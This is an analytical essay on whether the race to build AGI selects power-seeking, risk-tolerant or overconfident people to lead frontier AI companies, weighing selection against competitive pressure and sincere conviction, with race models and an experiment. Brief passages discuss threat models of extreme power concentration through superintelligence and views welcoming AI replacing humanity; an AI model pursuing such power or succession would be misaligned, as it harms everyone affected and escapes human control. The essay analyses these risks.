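# Whether the AI race selects power-seeking, risk-tolerant people to lead AI companies

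## What the claim says and what would count as selection

Frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general AI models. Most of them want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and each has rivals that want to build it first. Some critics of these companies, and some people who have worked inside them, argue that this race tends to put people in charge who want control, accept very large risks and believe that they should be the ones to build AGI. This can happen without anyone planning it. If such people start AI companies more often than others do, raise more money and win more of the fights over who is in charge, they will be overrepresented among the companies' leaders.

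How much the character of AI company leaders matters depends on how much power they could gain. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes through the leader of an AI company make up only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These are largely gut estimates, as their author says.

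### The companies and the people who run them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the AI race. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newest model third on a composite index of tests, behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot are close enough to appear in the same comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), models from all three beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office-style knowledge work. The argument about company leaders has mostly concerned the five companies other than Moonshot.

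| Company | Who runs it | How that person came to the post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Co-founded it in 2015; chief executive since 2019 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014; Google's own chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is an appointee |
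| xAI | Elon Musk | Founded it in 2023; it is now part of SpaceX, which he also founded and runs |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Co-founded the company in 2004; hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer in 2025 |

The name xAI is out of date, though most people still use it. Musk merged the company into SpaceX, where it became SpaceXAI, and in October 2026 he said it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

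Founders are common among the leaders of frontier AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names six company signatories of the voluntary safety accord that President Trump and a group of executives signed at the White House in September 2026: Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All but Pichai had founded or co-founded the company they represented, so there are hardly any appointed leaders at the frontier to compare the founders with.

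### Four claims in one

The argument bundles together several statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the leaders have a stronger power motive than other people, meaning a lasting desire to control or influence other people and events. The word "power" can mean several things. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) describes Altman, Amodei and Musk as selfish "along the metric of power", but he means a general ability to achieve ends before the others do. He thinks each man sincerely believes that the world would be better off if his own company won. Someone with a very strong power motive in this sense could have entirely decent aims.

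Another claim is that the leaders are more risk-tolerant, meaning that they are more willing to accept a chance of large loss for a chance of large gain when they judge the odds correctly. A separate claim is that they are overconfident, meaning that they misjudge the odds because they overestimate their own ability, judgement or chance of success. Risk tolerance and overconfidence are very hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a leader is certain that somebody will build AGI, and thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds it and 15% if his own company does. By his estimates, going ahead lowers the danger by five percentage points, so a timid person with the same beliefs would go ahead too. If the true figure for his own company is also 20%, he is overconfident. He shows unusual risk tolerance only if he wants the benefits so much that he would still take the gamble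 when he could stop everyone, including himself.

This is why the leaders' own alarming estimates are weaker evidence of risk tolerance than they seem. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an If Anyone Builds It page by critics who want AI development halted, cites Amodei's view that the technology has a 10 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic for civilization. The same critics' *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, who once put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". To infer risk tolerance from such an estimate, one would need to know what the speaker thinks would happen if he stopped. Willingness to gamble with one's own money also need not imply willingness to gamble with other people's lives. An entrepreneur who bets his savings on a restaurant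 risks his own money, whereas a catastrophe of the kind Amodei and Legg describe would fall on everyone.

Narcissism often comes up alongside overconfidence. Management researchers treat it as a personality trait measured on a scale, not a clinical diagnosis, and define it as a combination of grandiosity and a need for admiration. The belief that "it should be me" can look like grandiosity, but it can also be a correct judgement about the alternatives, so the belief alone is weak evidence of narcissism.

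The last statement concerns the cause. Even if AI leaders do want power and take risks, the AI race may not be the reason, because founders and chief executives in general might be like that. They certainly often want to keep control. Many founders use dual-class shares, which let a company sell stock to the public while a small group keeps most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all companies that listed that year. Cowen thinks the rivalry is standard competition with higher stakes than usual. To show that the *race* makes the difference, one would have to compare AI leaders with other technology founders, not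 with the general public.

### Where selection can happen

A selection effect is a difference between leaders and other people that comes from who enters, who survives and who wins, not from how the job changes them. In this field, it could arise at three points.

**Entry** is the decision to start a company. People who think that AGI is too dangerous to build, or that others would build it better, stay out. Those who enter disproportionately believe that they can be trusted with it. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, portrays Amodei as convinced that his work resembles building the atomic bomb and that he has to finish before less careful people do. This account of his motive is secondhand, but such a motive would lead a person to join a race.

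The dates in the table limit how much selection at entry can explain. Zuckerberg started a social network in 2004, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when there was little AGI race to join. VandeHei describes Hassabis as a scientist forced to sprint "in a race he didn't want". The race could have selected leaders at entry only at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the case for OpenAI is arguable because its founders were partly reacting to DeepMind.

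Next is **survival**, which requires a company to keep attracting the money, chips and staff it needs to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as showing $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Founders who make bolder promises may find it easier to raise that much, and VandeHei, following Roose, credits Altman with an ability "to sell anyone on anything". But investors who pick persuasive founders select for a power motive only if persuasive people also tend to want power.

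Wealth can protect a leader from this filter altogether. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report in The Information, based on anonymous insiders, that Musk told employees of Cursor in August 2026 that xAI had "fallen behind". SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion to catch up. Google is rich enough to have had similar protection. It had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its lightweight Flash range before the release that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits with returning it to the top three. A startup with one product and no rich parent would have had much less room for either lapse.

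**Contests for control** decide who stays in charge once a company exists. People who mind losing control will presumably fight harder to keep it and take more care over the legal arrangements that protect it. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single share with no claim on profits will give the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, while a separate trust will elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, but Lichtenberg mentions limits on their control. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain, and it follows the public's votes if most of them cannot agree on how to vote it. No single founder controls the share, so the arrangement differs from one man holding a majority. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has formal control.

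Cautious people also select themselves out by resigning. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who warned in September 2026 that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Each resignation of this kind removes a cautious person whom the company might later have chosen as a leader. Over time, this would make the leadership less cautious even if every contest for the top job were fair.

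### Selection, incentives and change in office

Two things other than selection could explain how leaders behave. The position may create incentives that would lead almost anyone to behave the same way, or holding power may change people. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers both selection and change in people who might use AI to take over governments. It argues that those willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that power may also corrupt people who began with good intentions. It adds that selection might instead favour unusually competent people who took power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours does not find this hopeful version very convincing, but selection could in principle work that way.

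The cleanest way to separate the explanations is to imagine that a board replaces the chief executive of a frontier company tomorrow.

If incentives explain the conduct, replacing the leader changes very little. The successor faces the same rivals and investors, and at Anthropic would also inherit the $800 billion in computing commitments and the need to earn the money to pay for them. The departed leader should act with more restraint once he is running something that isn't in a race.

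If selection explains a leader's behavior, his successor should behave differently from him starting in the first week, and he should carry his habits into his next job. The first test works only if the successor has not come through the same selection process. A board that promotes the deputy who fought hardest for the post, or hires the founder of a rival company, will probably get similar behavior, and an observer would wrongly attribute the continuity to incentives.

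If holding office changes people, a successor starts out behaving differently from the predecessor and becomes more like them over some years. To distinguish this from a slow response to incentives, we would need to see how people behave after leaving office, since someone changed by power should stay changed for a while after losing it.

Real cases will mix all three, and they can strengthen each other. A risk-tolerant founder who signs giant contracts and provokes rivals into matching them creates pressures that will constrain a more cautious successor. Someone who ran the replacement test at that point would find a strong incentive effect and miss the selection that had produced it.

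Public statements do not separate the explanations well either. Altman has voiced the fear that too few people could end up controlling AI (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*), but people with or without a strong power motive could have reason to say so. Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models, but Umoh points out that his limits depend on the whole industry moving together. A reluctant competitor would ask for that condition, but so might a leader who wants to win and sees no disadvantage in proposing terms that rivals may refuse. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a stricter test, under which a company that really feels forced to race should be "begging world leaders" to end the race. How hard a leader pushes for binding limits and what he gives up to get them are better evidence than whether he says he favours them.

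### Why the inference is hard

There are only five companies. Even with a perfect personality test, a researcher using the usual statistical standards would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average AI leader scored about 1.25 standard deviations above the average for other technology founders, or higher than nearly nine in ten of them. For the same chance of detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation, the researcher would need more than thirty leaders. Including Chinese companies such as Moonshot would enlarge the sample somewhat, but the documents that critics rely on seldom cover them.

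The five are not independent cases, either. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei worked there. Cowen thinks the main theme of Roose's book is that these three men do not trust one another with powerful AI. If each is racing because of the other two, they are closer to one observation than to three. All five companies are also on the list because they succeeded. A fair test would need to include founders who failed and people who considered starting an AI company but decided against it, about whom there is almost no information.

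Researchers also have no direct personality measures for any of these people, so they must rely on conduct and testimony. Their reasoning can easily become circular if they infer a strong power motive from a leader's fight for control and then use that motive to explain the fight. To avoid this, they need evidence of the trait from outside the contest it is supposed to explain. Journalists' portraits help a little, but VandeHei's sketches condense another writer's account, which itself draws on former colleagues with grievances of their own.

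The documents are better evidence than the portraits, but they are also biased, because how bad a leader looks in them depends partly on whether a lawsuit has made the leader's private messages public. Many of the messages that critics quote, including a 2017 email about the danger of an "AGI dictatorship", became public through the legal fight between Musk and OpenAI, in which each side had reasons to disclose the most damaging material about the other. DeepMind and Meta have had no comparable lawsuit between their founders over AGI, so far less of their leaders' private correspondence on the subject is public.

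## The case that the race favours people who want control

Critics and insiders usually make this argument in pieces. Put together in its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. Building AGI looks reckless to cautious people, so they stay out. Those who understood the danger "simply didn't start AI companies", in the words of If Anyone Builds It.
2. Those who enter believe that they are safer hands than their rivals. Of Amodei, Altman and Musk, Cowen writes that each believes "the others cannot be trusted" with extremely powerful AI.
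3. Money and talent follow the boldest founders. The way of thinking most alert to AI catastrophe is not the one that "woos VCs" (venture capitalists), according to Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025).
4. People who are skilled at holding power outlast the rest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that the person in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power".

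If all this is true, the people who remain at the top will tend to want control, take large risks and think they should be the ones to build AGI. None of the people quoted defends the whole argument, and some reject parts of it.

### Who stays out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the If Anyone Builds It pages to accompany their 2025 book, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current methods. They recall that in 2015 people who said this seriously in public got puzzled looks. Some people already worried that making a superintelligence safe might be as difficult as launching a rocket, but "None of them founded OpenAI." Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the future leaders beforehand, and that almost all had seen the arguments and found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine.

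The premise that people who start AI companies do not really understand the danger is hard to reconcile with what the founders were saying. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If Anyone Builds It quotes both statements and suggests that some of the people who talked this way did not feel what they were saying and never pictured their own families dead. That may be right, but it makes the premise difficult to test, because no founder can be a counterexample if starting an AI company proves that the founder did not really understand the danger.

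The same disagreement came up under Kidd's post. Kidd helps to run MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and wants more people in his field to start organisations. He describes the thinking most attuned to catastrophe as "skeptical, risk-averse, theory-focused", though he warns that his post is mostly "hot takes". One commenter asked whether the central examples of AI safety founders weren't the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd preferred to list research groups, training programmes and other organisations outside the frontier companies. If the commenter is right, worry about AI has drawn some people into the race and kept others out. The difference between them would then be that the founders trusted their own ability to handle the danger.

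Some of that trust must be misplaced. If Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that the world would be best off with his own company in front, at least two of them overrate their own companies or underrate the others. We can't tell from this how large their mistakes are, or whether they come from vanity or from bad experiences with the other two.

Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the industry's harshest critics, find it unsurprising that the chief executive of a bold new company overestimates the chance of success, because people who do so are more likely to attempt the problem in the first place. The same selection effect would apply to people who open restaurants. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because failure would be so much worse, and they explicitly deny that it is different because it has "especially reckless people at the helm".

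Yudkowsky and Soares explain much of the risk-taking by habit instead. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's estimate for a civilisational catastrophe, 10%, is ten thousand times as high. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people in AI have got used to such numbers by discussing them casually with colleagues. If they are right, a leader who talks calmly about a 10% risk may have learned to do so while working in AI.

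Musk has given another reason for joining. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to make the Terminator films come true, but had realised that it would happen with or without him. "I'd rather be a participant," he said. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. These remarks suggest a very high tolerance for risk, although he was describing a danger he thought he couldn't prevent. He also didn't say there that AI would be safer in his hands, so the premise about safer hands does not fully describe even the three men Cowen had in mind.

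### What investors reward

Another commenter on Kidd's post explained that investors would prefer risk-seeking founders because an investor can lose only what they put in but can gain many times that amount.

Suppose a fund can invest $1 million in either a cautious founder, who has a 90% chance of turning it into $1.5 million, or a bold one, who has a 3% chance of turning it into $100 million and will otherwise lose it all. The cautious founder returns $1.35 million on average and the bold one $3 million, so a fund that makes a hundred such investments should back the bold founders. Now suppose each bold founder's plan also has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $100 million, more than thirty times the expected return, but the fund can still lose only its $1 million, so it has no financial reason to choose differently.

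The fund also relies on its companies failing independently, so that a few great successes pay for the failures. Contrarian founders help with this because each of them tries something different. Society cannot spread its risk this way if a single company's failure could kill everyone, because the other companies' successes could not make up for it.

The commenter was discussing AI safety organisations and concluded that their founders should be averse to risk. Kidd replied that most such startups could do little damage, but he made an exception for anyone who creates a new frontier AI company. They therefore disagreed about safety organisations but not about frontier AI companies.

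The argument is a good reason to expect risk-takers among founders who depend on venture capital, but it applies less well to frontier AI today. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of their own profits. An investor who buys into a company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars cannot expect a hundredfold return, and has more to lose from a reckless founder. Anthropic has raised huge sums while presenting itself as the careful company, so investors evidently don't insist on a founder who is indifferent to danger. An investor who wants a large upside also has no obvious reason to prefer a founder who refuses to give up power, and might well prefer one who could be replaced.

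If Anyone Builds It doubts that recklessness ruins companies before they can do much harm, and gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and 346 people died in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight control system had flaws that management knew about and played down. Both companies are still giants. But they were run by professional managers, not founders, and Yudkowsky and Soares blame the conduct on pressure to get products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. The examples show that companies that cut corners can survive competition, but they aren't evidence that competition selects reckless leaders. Competitive pressure on whoever is in charge would explain them at least as well.

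Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the business school IMD, argues more broadly that "dark" traits can help leaders succeed in ordinary technology companies. In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (IMD, 2023), published in the week when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, he draws on a summary of research on chief executives to discuss four such traits: overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism (being able and willing to manipulate others) and abusiveness. He argues that a willingness to take big risks may persuade people to invest in an unproven technology, a narcissistic chief executive may attract staff and money, and a Machiavellian one may outmanoeuvre competitors. Investors lose their money when such a leader fails at an ordinary technology company, but a failure with AI, which Watkins compares to a weapon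 of mass destruction, could harm everyone.

He points out that the US military screens the people who handle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and offers his own illustrative questionnaire, which begins with "I am a risk-taker." He thinks its first three sections, on impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy, would rule out chief executives with dark traits. But AI founders would probably pass some of the items. One is about difficulty with long-term projects, and Hassabis and Altman have each pursued AGI for more than a decade.

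The article offers little evidence about AI leaders. Watkins did not measure anyone's traits, and his one specific worry about Altman's character comes from an old New Yorker interview in which Altman said he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of a synthetic virus or a war. Someone who prepares that thoroughly could just as easily be unusually cautious. The article also treats overconfidence and risk-taking as one trait, so it cannot help distinguish them. Its useful idea is that an industry can reward the same traits for years without much harm and then become dangerous when the technology changes, which can happen without a race.

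### Who keeps control

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. His full answer was more hedged than the short quotation suggests. He said his view "right now" was that the person in charge would most likely be very good with the way of power, "with very few exceptions", and that it would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". When OpenAI's lawyer asked what this person would be in charge of, Sutskever answered "AGI". Asked why he thought so, he said, "That's how the world seems to work." He thought it "not impossible" but "very hard for someone who would be described as a saint to make it", and added that it was worth trying.

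Sutskever worked at OpenAI for years, so his opinion carries some weight. But he was talking about people who are good at power. Some of them may not want it, and many people who do want it are bad at getting it. His reason, if correct, would also apply to governments and banks, so the AI race does not explain the pattern. He was also not a neutral observer, since he had recommended in 2023 that OpenAI's board dismiss Altman, and he co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving.

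According to Nonzero's *Sam Altman Goes Full Emperor*, Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, told a journalist in 2016 that Altman was extremely good at gaining power. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, finds this more frightening than Altman's wealth. Graham had worked closely with Altman and made the remark years before the OpenAI board tried to remove him, so the outcome of that dispute could not have influenced it. Once again, though, the remark is about Altman's ability to gain power rather than his desire for it.

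Altman's own statements can be read as evidence both for and against a desire for control. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* relays a passage from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in which Altman praises a book about Napoleon and calls Napoleon "deeply flawed" but impressive. It also reports his stated aim that superintelligence should be cheap and easy to get, and that no single person, company or country should hold too much of it. Both are weak evidence, because a taste in biographies reveals very little about motives and anyone can state a good aim. When Musk's lawyers challenged his credibility in court in 2026, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

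After an alleged arson attack on his home in April 2026, he also wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". PC Gamer notes that he was referring to the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, not to AGI itself. If he is right, people with an ordinary interest in power could become preoccupied with control once they are close to having it. The race would then produce the kind of leaders critics describe even if it did not select for them.

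### Moral views that could justify the gamble

A leader might also accept a risk of human extinction on principle. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a large fraction of the people who develop AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever produces the most total wellbeing, no matter who or what experiences it. If AIs can feel, and can get more pleasure than people from the same resources, total wellbeing might be greatest in a world where AIs have all the resources. Hendrycks fears that utilitarians would give up certain human survival for a chance at that world.

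The essay's figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, and that about 5% accept it because they think AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they cover the whole profession rather than its chief executives. Hendrycks's evidence about the leaders is mostly biographical. For example, Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the main organisations in effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He also has a tie to one of Anthropic's rivals, since xAI listed him as an adviser when it launched in 2023.

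Total utilitarianism can also make people more careful. Under this theory, being replaced by AIs that felt nothing would be about the worst possible outcome, and Hendrycks himself writes that utilitarians treat the survival of some kind of intelligent life as the overriding priority. The gamble appeals only to a utilitarian who is fairly confident that the AIs would be conscious and happy.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, described a similar motive to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to proceedings on openparliament.ca. He said some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. He also listed the desire to make "tons of money" and the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will." Wanting AI to replace humanity could explain why someone takes a risk that others would refuse, but it adds little to the case that the *race* selects such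 people. According to Hendrycks, utilitarians spread through AI companies because effective altruists preferred to hire one another. They could have done that without any rivals. Companies may even push out people who support AI succession too openly. An xAI employee posted in favour of it and later announced that he was no longer at the company.

### What the conclusion needs

The premises concern different traits, and the conclusion can lose some of them without collapsing.

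| Premise | What it concerns | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious people stay out | Risk | Leaders could still be risk-takers if investors prefer them |
| Those who enter think they are safer hands than their rivals | Optimism, where they are wrong | The "it should be me" part of the conclusion fails |
| Money and talent follow the boldest | Risk and optimism, which investors cannot easily tell apart | Leaders could still be risk-takers if cautious people stay out |
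| People skilled at holding power outlast the rest | Power | The claim about control loses its main support |

Even if all four hold, the claim about control depends on two further premises that its supporters rarely state. The first is that people who are good at holding power also tend to want it. This is plausible, because people practise what they care about, but neither Sutskever nor Graham said it. The second is that the AI race rewards these traits more strongly than business in general does.

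The argument also becomes far weaker if the traits do not tend to occur in the same people. Suppose that one in ten potential founders wants control unusually strongly, and that these people are twice as likely as others to start an AI company, twice as likely to raise enough money once they have started it, and twice as likely to then win the fights over who runs it. Together, these advantages would make them 47% of the leaders. But the premises suggest that self-belief helps people start companies, risk-taking helps them attract investors, and skill with power helps them win fights for control. If wanting control were linked only to skill with power, people who want control would have just one of the three advantages and would make up 18% of the leaders.

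## Two rival explanations: competitive pressure and sincere conviction

A chief executive could rush a dangerous technology without an unusual appetite for power or risk. He might fear that rivals will overtake him if he slows down alone, or sincerely believe that the world will be better off if his company builds it first.

### How a race can make ordinary people cut corners

Racing dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to move faster or accept more risk because each fears another will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure that later work on AI races still cites.

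In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

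Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds as long as somebody does, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, they take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

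With μ set to 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The chance of disaster is then:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

All the teams in any one cell have identical preferences, and none enjoys risk. The danger comes from the number of rivals and how much each minds losing.

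More information makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

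Leaders' characters can still matter in this model because they can affect enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and don't ask where it comes from. It could come from the prize, if the winner takes the whole market, from a belief that the rival would misuse AI, or from a desire to be the one in charge.

Changing one leader in the model can cut the overall risk from 50% to about 12%. If someone with an enmity of 0 takes charge of one of the two teams with an enmity of 1, that team takes full precautions. The other team then wins two times in three, so it has more to lose from a disaster of its own making, and it raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. So the model supports the pressure explanation only if almost anyone who ran a frontier AI company would mind losing about equally.

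### What people do when someone puts them in a race

An experiment gives some support to the idea that ordinary people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, a player chose between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely a setback was to wipe out their earnings. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

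Before the race, the players also chose among gambles, which measured their risk tolerance. This measure did not significantly predict who would choose Unsafe, but the rival's last move did. Among players who were level with their rivals and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

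Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses, and ran them after their main hypotheses failed. There are also signs that the players differed in ways the gambles did not detect. Those who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they had seen the rival do anything, tended to choose it more often later. Winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers on average, so anyone who studied only the winners would overestimate how reckless the players were as a group. The players also risked only their own earnings, and the researchers had put them in the race, so we can't infer from their behaviour who would have chosen to join it.

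### When the same pressure produces restraint

Rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that care only about profit and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

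If this danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and two firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as the research. In between, the same two firms might either race because each expects the other to, or hold back because each expects the other to hold back.

This weakens the claim that the situation would make almost anyone race. In the middle range, what a leader's rivals expect of him could decide the outcome, and a reputation for wanting to win no matter what would make restraint harder. Secrecy would also make it harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can hide its progress for a while gains more from cheating, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and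 can't respond to one another.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the pressure explanation more directly. It disputes the view, common among supporters of racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, may bring smaller gains than people expect, and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a leader who races has either misjudged his interests or wants to win for some other reason.

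Richard Ngo, who was working at OpenAI when he made the argument, describes a kind of pressure that doesn't depend on rivals. He calls a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising a lot of money, gaining influence in government or keeping its research secret. He was writing mainly about people who work on AI safety, but he thinks companies trying to build AGI are also strongly power-seeking in this sense. This doesn't show whether their members are selfish, since nobody can get much done without some power. A company full of modest people would still need chips, capital and support from officials. A company's growing power is therefore very poor evidence to an outsider about what its leader wants.

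### Leaders who think it matters who wins

Cowen thinks people should believe AI chief executives when they say their motives are altruistic. Amodei, Altman and Musk already have plenty of money, so he finds it "too cynical" to attribute their rivalry to greed. He thinks they sincerely worry about safety but worry even more about not winning. He doesn't claim they are right to think their own victory would be best for the world.

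Cowen's source is Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, which draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders, according to the publisher's description on Porchlight Books' site. VandeHei, whose summary also uses Roose's interviews and podcast appearances, gives three leaders different motives, and conviction fits some of them better than others.

It fits Amodei best. He used to give every new employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged other physicists to keep it secret, drafted the letter that led the United States to build the bomb, and then fought to restrain its use. VandeHei is unsure whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI.

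Hassabis seems to have responded more to competitive pressure. He had imagined that scientists and world leaders would govern the laboratory that built advanced AI, and that the public would see the AI only after the big problems were solved. He also doubted that simply making language models bigger would work as well as Altman and Amodei thought, but he ended up using that method to compete with both of them.

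Roose's account of Altman, as VandeHei relays it, gives less support to either explanation. Roose stresses Altman's belief that AI will keep improving as companies make it bigger, but calls his purpose a "mystery". Former colleagues accuse Altman of telling different people different things. He has defended his honesty in court, and some of the people who distrust him now run rival companies.

The leaders give two kinds of reasons for building AI. The first is its benefits. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Amodei said that AI would help to cure cancer and might help to eradicate tropical diseases, but he also spoke of "immense and grave risks". The second is concern about who would build it otherwise. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes an account of a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk feared that machines would destroy humanity. According to this account, Page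 insisted on pursuing his utopia and called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Someone who left such a conversation believing that Google would accept human extinction would have an unselfish reason to want a competitor.

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, sees the same reasoning at each new company. He told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety before they started DeepMind. Musk and Altman then discussed founding OpenAI as a more responsible alternative, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't think it was safe enough. Mallaby calls the leaders' mixture of fear and excitement "an enlarged version of all of us". He and Mounk also discuss the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that the thrill of discovery is hard to resist even for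 people who worry about where it will lead, a motive that would exist even without rivals.

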